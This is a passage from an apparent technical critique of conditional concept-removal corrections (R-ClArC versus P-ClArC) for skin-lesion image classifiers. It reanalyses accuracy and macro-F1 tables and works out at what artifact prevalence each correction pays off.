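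A fairer test would include an equal number of class 1 birds with boxes. The uncorrected model would probably get nearly all of those right, since the box indicates class 1, so its average over the two groups would be about 56%. If the detector found 97% of the boxes in both groups, the corrected model would get about 97% of the class 0 birds and 3% of the class 1 birds right, which averages 50%. The correction would then have moved most of the errors from class 0 to class 1 without raising the average.

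These percentages are also imprecise because each is based on only 33 images. The 27.3% for VGG-16 is 9 of 33 images, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 44%. The F1 scores on artifact images are even more sensitive to individual errors, because the set contains only one true class. In ResNet-18, a single error lowered the F1 score from 100% to 49.2%.

### Results on skin lesions

The table again gives percentages. "Real artifacts" means original photographs that contain a band-aid, a skin marker or a reflection, and "poisoned" means the set with pasted reflections.

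| Network and measure | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class | R-ClArC, presence | R-ClArC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18** | | | | | |
| Clean accuracy | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Accuracy, real artifacts | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| Accuracy, poisoned | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| Macro-F1, poisoned | 50.2 | 14.4 | 52.4 | 43.8 | 50.2 |
| Artifact relevance, poisoned | 23.9 | 19.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 | 21.9 |
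| **VGG-16** | | | | | |
| Clean accuracy | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Accuracy, real artifacts | 78.6 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Accuracy, poisoned | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| Macro-F1, poisoned | 17.7 | 24.3 | 32.1 | 15.4 | 20.8 |
| Artifact relevance, poisoned | 46.3 | 21.1 | 27.2 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| **EfficientNet-B0** | | | | | |
| Clean accuracy | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
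| Accuracy, real artifacts | 83.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| Accuracy, poisoned | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| Macro-F1, poisoned | 57.1 | 8.5 | 53.0 | 45.1 | 56.3 |
| Artifact relevance, poisoned | 22.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 17.7 |

On clean images, adding a condition again prevented most of the loss. P-ClArC lost between 16 and 34 points, while the largest loss with a condition was 6.7 points, for the class condition in EfficientNet-B0.

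The results for real artifacts come from only 56 images, so one image changes accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The apparent gain in VGG-16, from 78.6% to 83.9%, amounts to three images. The drop in EfficientNet-B0 is too large to dismiss as a few images, because every correction made the network misclassify 13 or 14 of the 47 images it had classified correctly.

With P-ClArC, EfficientNet-B0 has a clean accuracy of 51.5% and a macro-F1 of 8.5%. A model would get the same scores by giving one answer for every image, presumably "ordinary mole", the most common of the eight classes. On the poisoned set, that answer scores 51.7%, and only six of the 15 poisoned accuracies in the table are higher.

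P-ClArC did best in only one case, VGG-16, where it raised poisoned accuracy from 20.1% to 56.8%, compared with 47.7% for the class condition. Bareeva and colleagues suggest that suppressing the artifact everywhere may help when every image contains it. But 56.8% is only five points better than giving the same answer for every image, and the class condition has a higher macro-F1, at 32.1% against 24.3%.

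### Does R-ClArC always beat the uncorrected model?

Bareeva and colleagues write that R-ClArC consistently outperforms the uncorrected models on the poisoned lesions. The class condition did raise accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet-18, however, the presence condition lowered accuracy from 50.1% to 46.2%, and the combined condition raised it by only 0.2 points.

The results were less favourable for macro-F1, which rose in three of the nine combinations of network and condition, stayed the same in one and fell in five. In EfficientNet-B0, all three conditions raised accuracy but lowered macro-F1, so the gains came with worse results on some of the rarer classes.

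In VGG-16, the presence condition reached only 27.6%, even though this test should have suited it because every image contains a reflection. Bareeva and colleagues attribute such results to conditions that fail to trigger. The detectors learned from real artifacts, so they may miss many pasted ones despite their high accuracy on held-out images.

The presence condition may also do worse because it suppresses only the artifacts it detects. P-ClArC suppresses all three artifacts, and the class condition suppresses skin markers along with reflections whenever the network predicts benign keratosis. Removing the marker direction may account for part of their advantage. Projecting out only the reflection direction in every poisoned image would separate the two explanations. If accuracy stayed near 27.6%, the detector would not be the main problem.

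### Evidence from other researchers

There seems to be no independent replication of these results. Delzer and Bender left R-ClArC out of their comparison because it was too recent, and *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* tested only P-ClArC. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* includes R-ClArC, under the name "reactive P-ClArC", but three of its four authors also helped develop R-ClArC.

Independent work supports the reason for adding a condition. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tested projection without a condition on large pretrained vision networks, with a small classifier as the model head. In one of these networks, DINOv2, projecting out a skin lesion artifact changed accuracy on images without that artifact by 9.0 points for pattern directions and 1.6 points for SVM filters, averaged over four artifacts.

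They also pasted text watermarks onto ImageNet pictures and measured how much of the lost accuracy a projection failed to restore. In the SigLIP network, the pattern left 11% of the loss for one pairing of watermark and class and 19% for another, while the SVM filter left 39% and 69%. The pattern removed more of the watermark's effect here but did more harm on the skin lesions, and conditional projection is meant for this situation.

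P-ClArC could do less harm than these figures suggest. Zaigrajew and colleagues set the position along the artifact direction to zero instead of the clean reference value, which can give the head activations unlike those it was trained on. The skin lesion figures also vary a lot between artifacts, averaging 9.0 points with a margin of 6.7.

### Which correction is best depends on how common the artifact is

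The results for VGG-16 on skin lesions can be turned into a deployment choice. This calculation is not in the paper either. If a share q of the images has the artifact, the expected accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × poisoned accuracy

| Share of images with the artifact | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class | R-ClArC, presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78.3 | 63.7 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
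| 20% | 67.6 | 62.4 | 72.1 | 68.9 |
| 40% | 55.7 | 61.0 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
| 80% | 32.0 | 58.2 | 53.8 | 37.9 |

A correction breaks even with the uncorrected model when

q = clean loss / (clean loss + poisoned gain)

The class condition loses 1.3 points on clean images and gains 27.6 on poisoned ones, so it breaks even when 4.5% of images contain the artifact (1.3 / 28.9). The presence condition is slightly better than the class condition up to 4.7%. The class condition is best between 4.7% and 61%, and P-ClArC is best above 61%.

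The best choice is different in the other networks. In ResNet-18, the class condition has the highest poisoned accuracy and loses no accuracy on clean images, so it is best however common the artifact is. In EfficientNet-B0, leaving the model uncorrected is best when fewer than 15% of images contain the artifact, the combined condition is best from 15% to 68%, and the class condition is best above that. P-ClArC is never the best choice in either network.

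These thresholds apply when the artifact is a reflection like the pasted ones and is equally common in every diagnosis. If the artifact is still associated with its usual class, a correction may not help. On the 56 photographs with real artifacts, VGG-16 was 78.6% accurate both without a correction and with the class condition.

The lower threshold is also sensitive to small errors in the measured clean accuracy. If the class condition actually lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points instead of 1.3, the threshold would rise from 4.5% to 7.7%.

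Finally, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. A clinic would need the accuracy for each diagnosis, with and without the artifact, and could then weight each kind of error by how serious it is before comparing the corrections.
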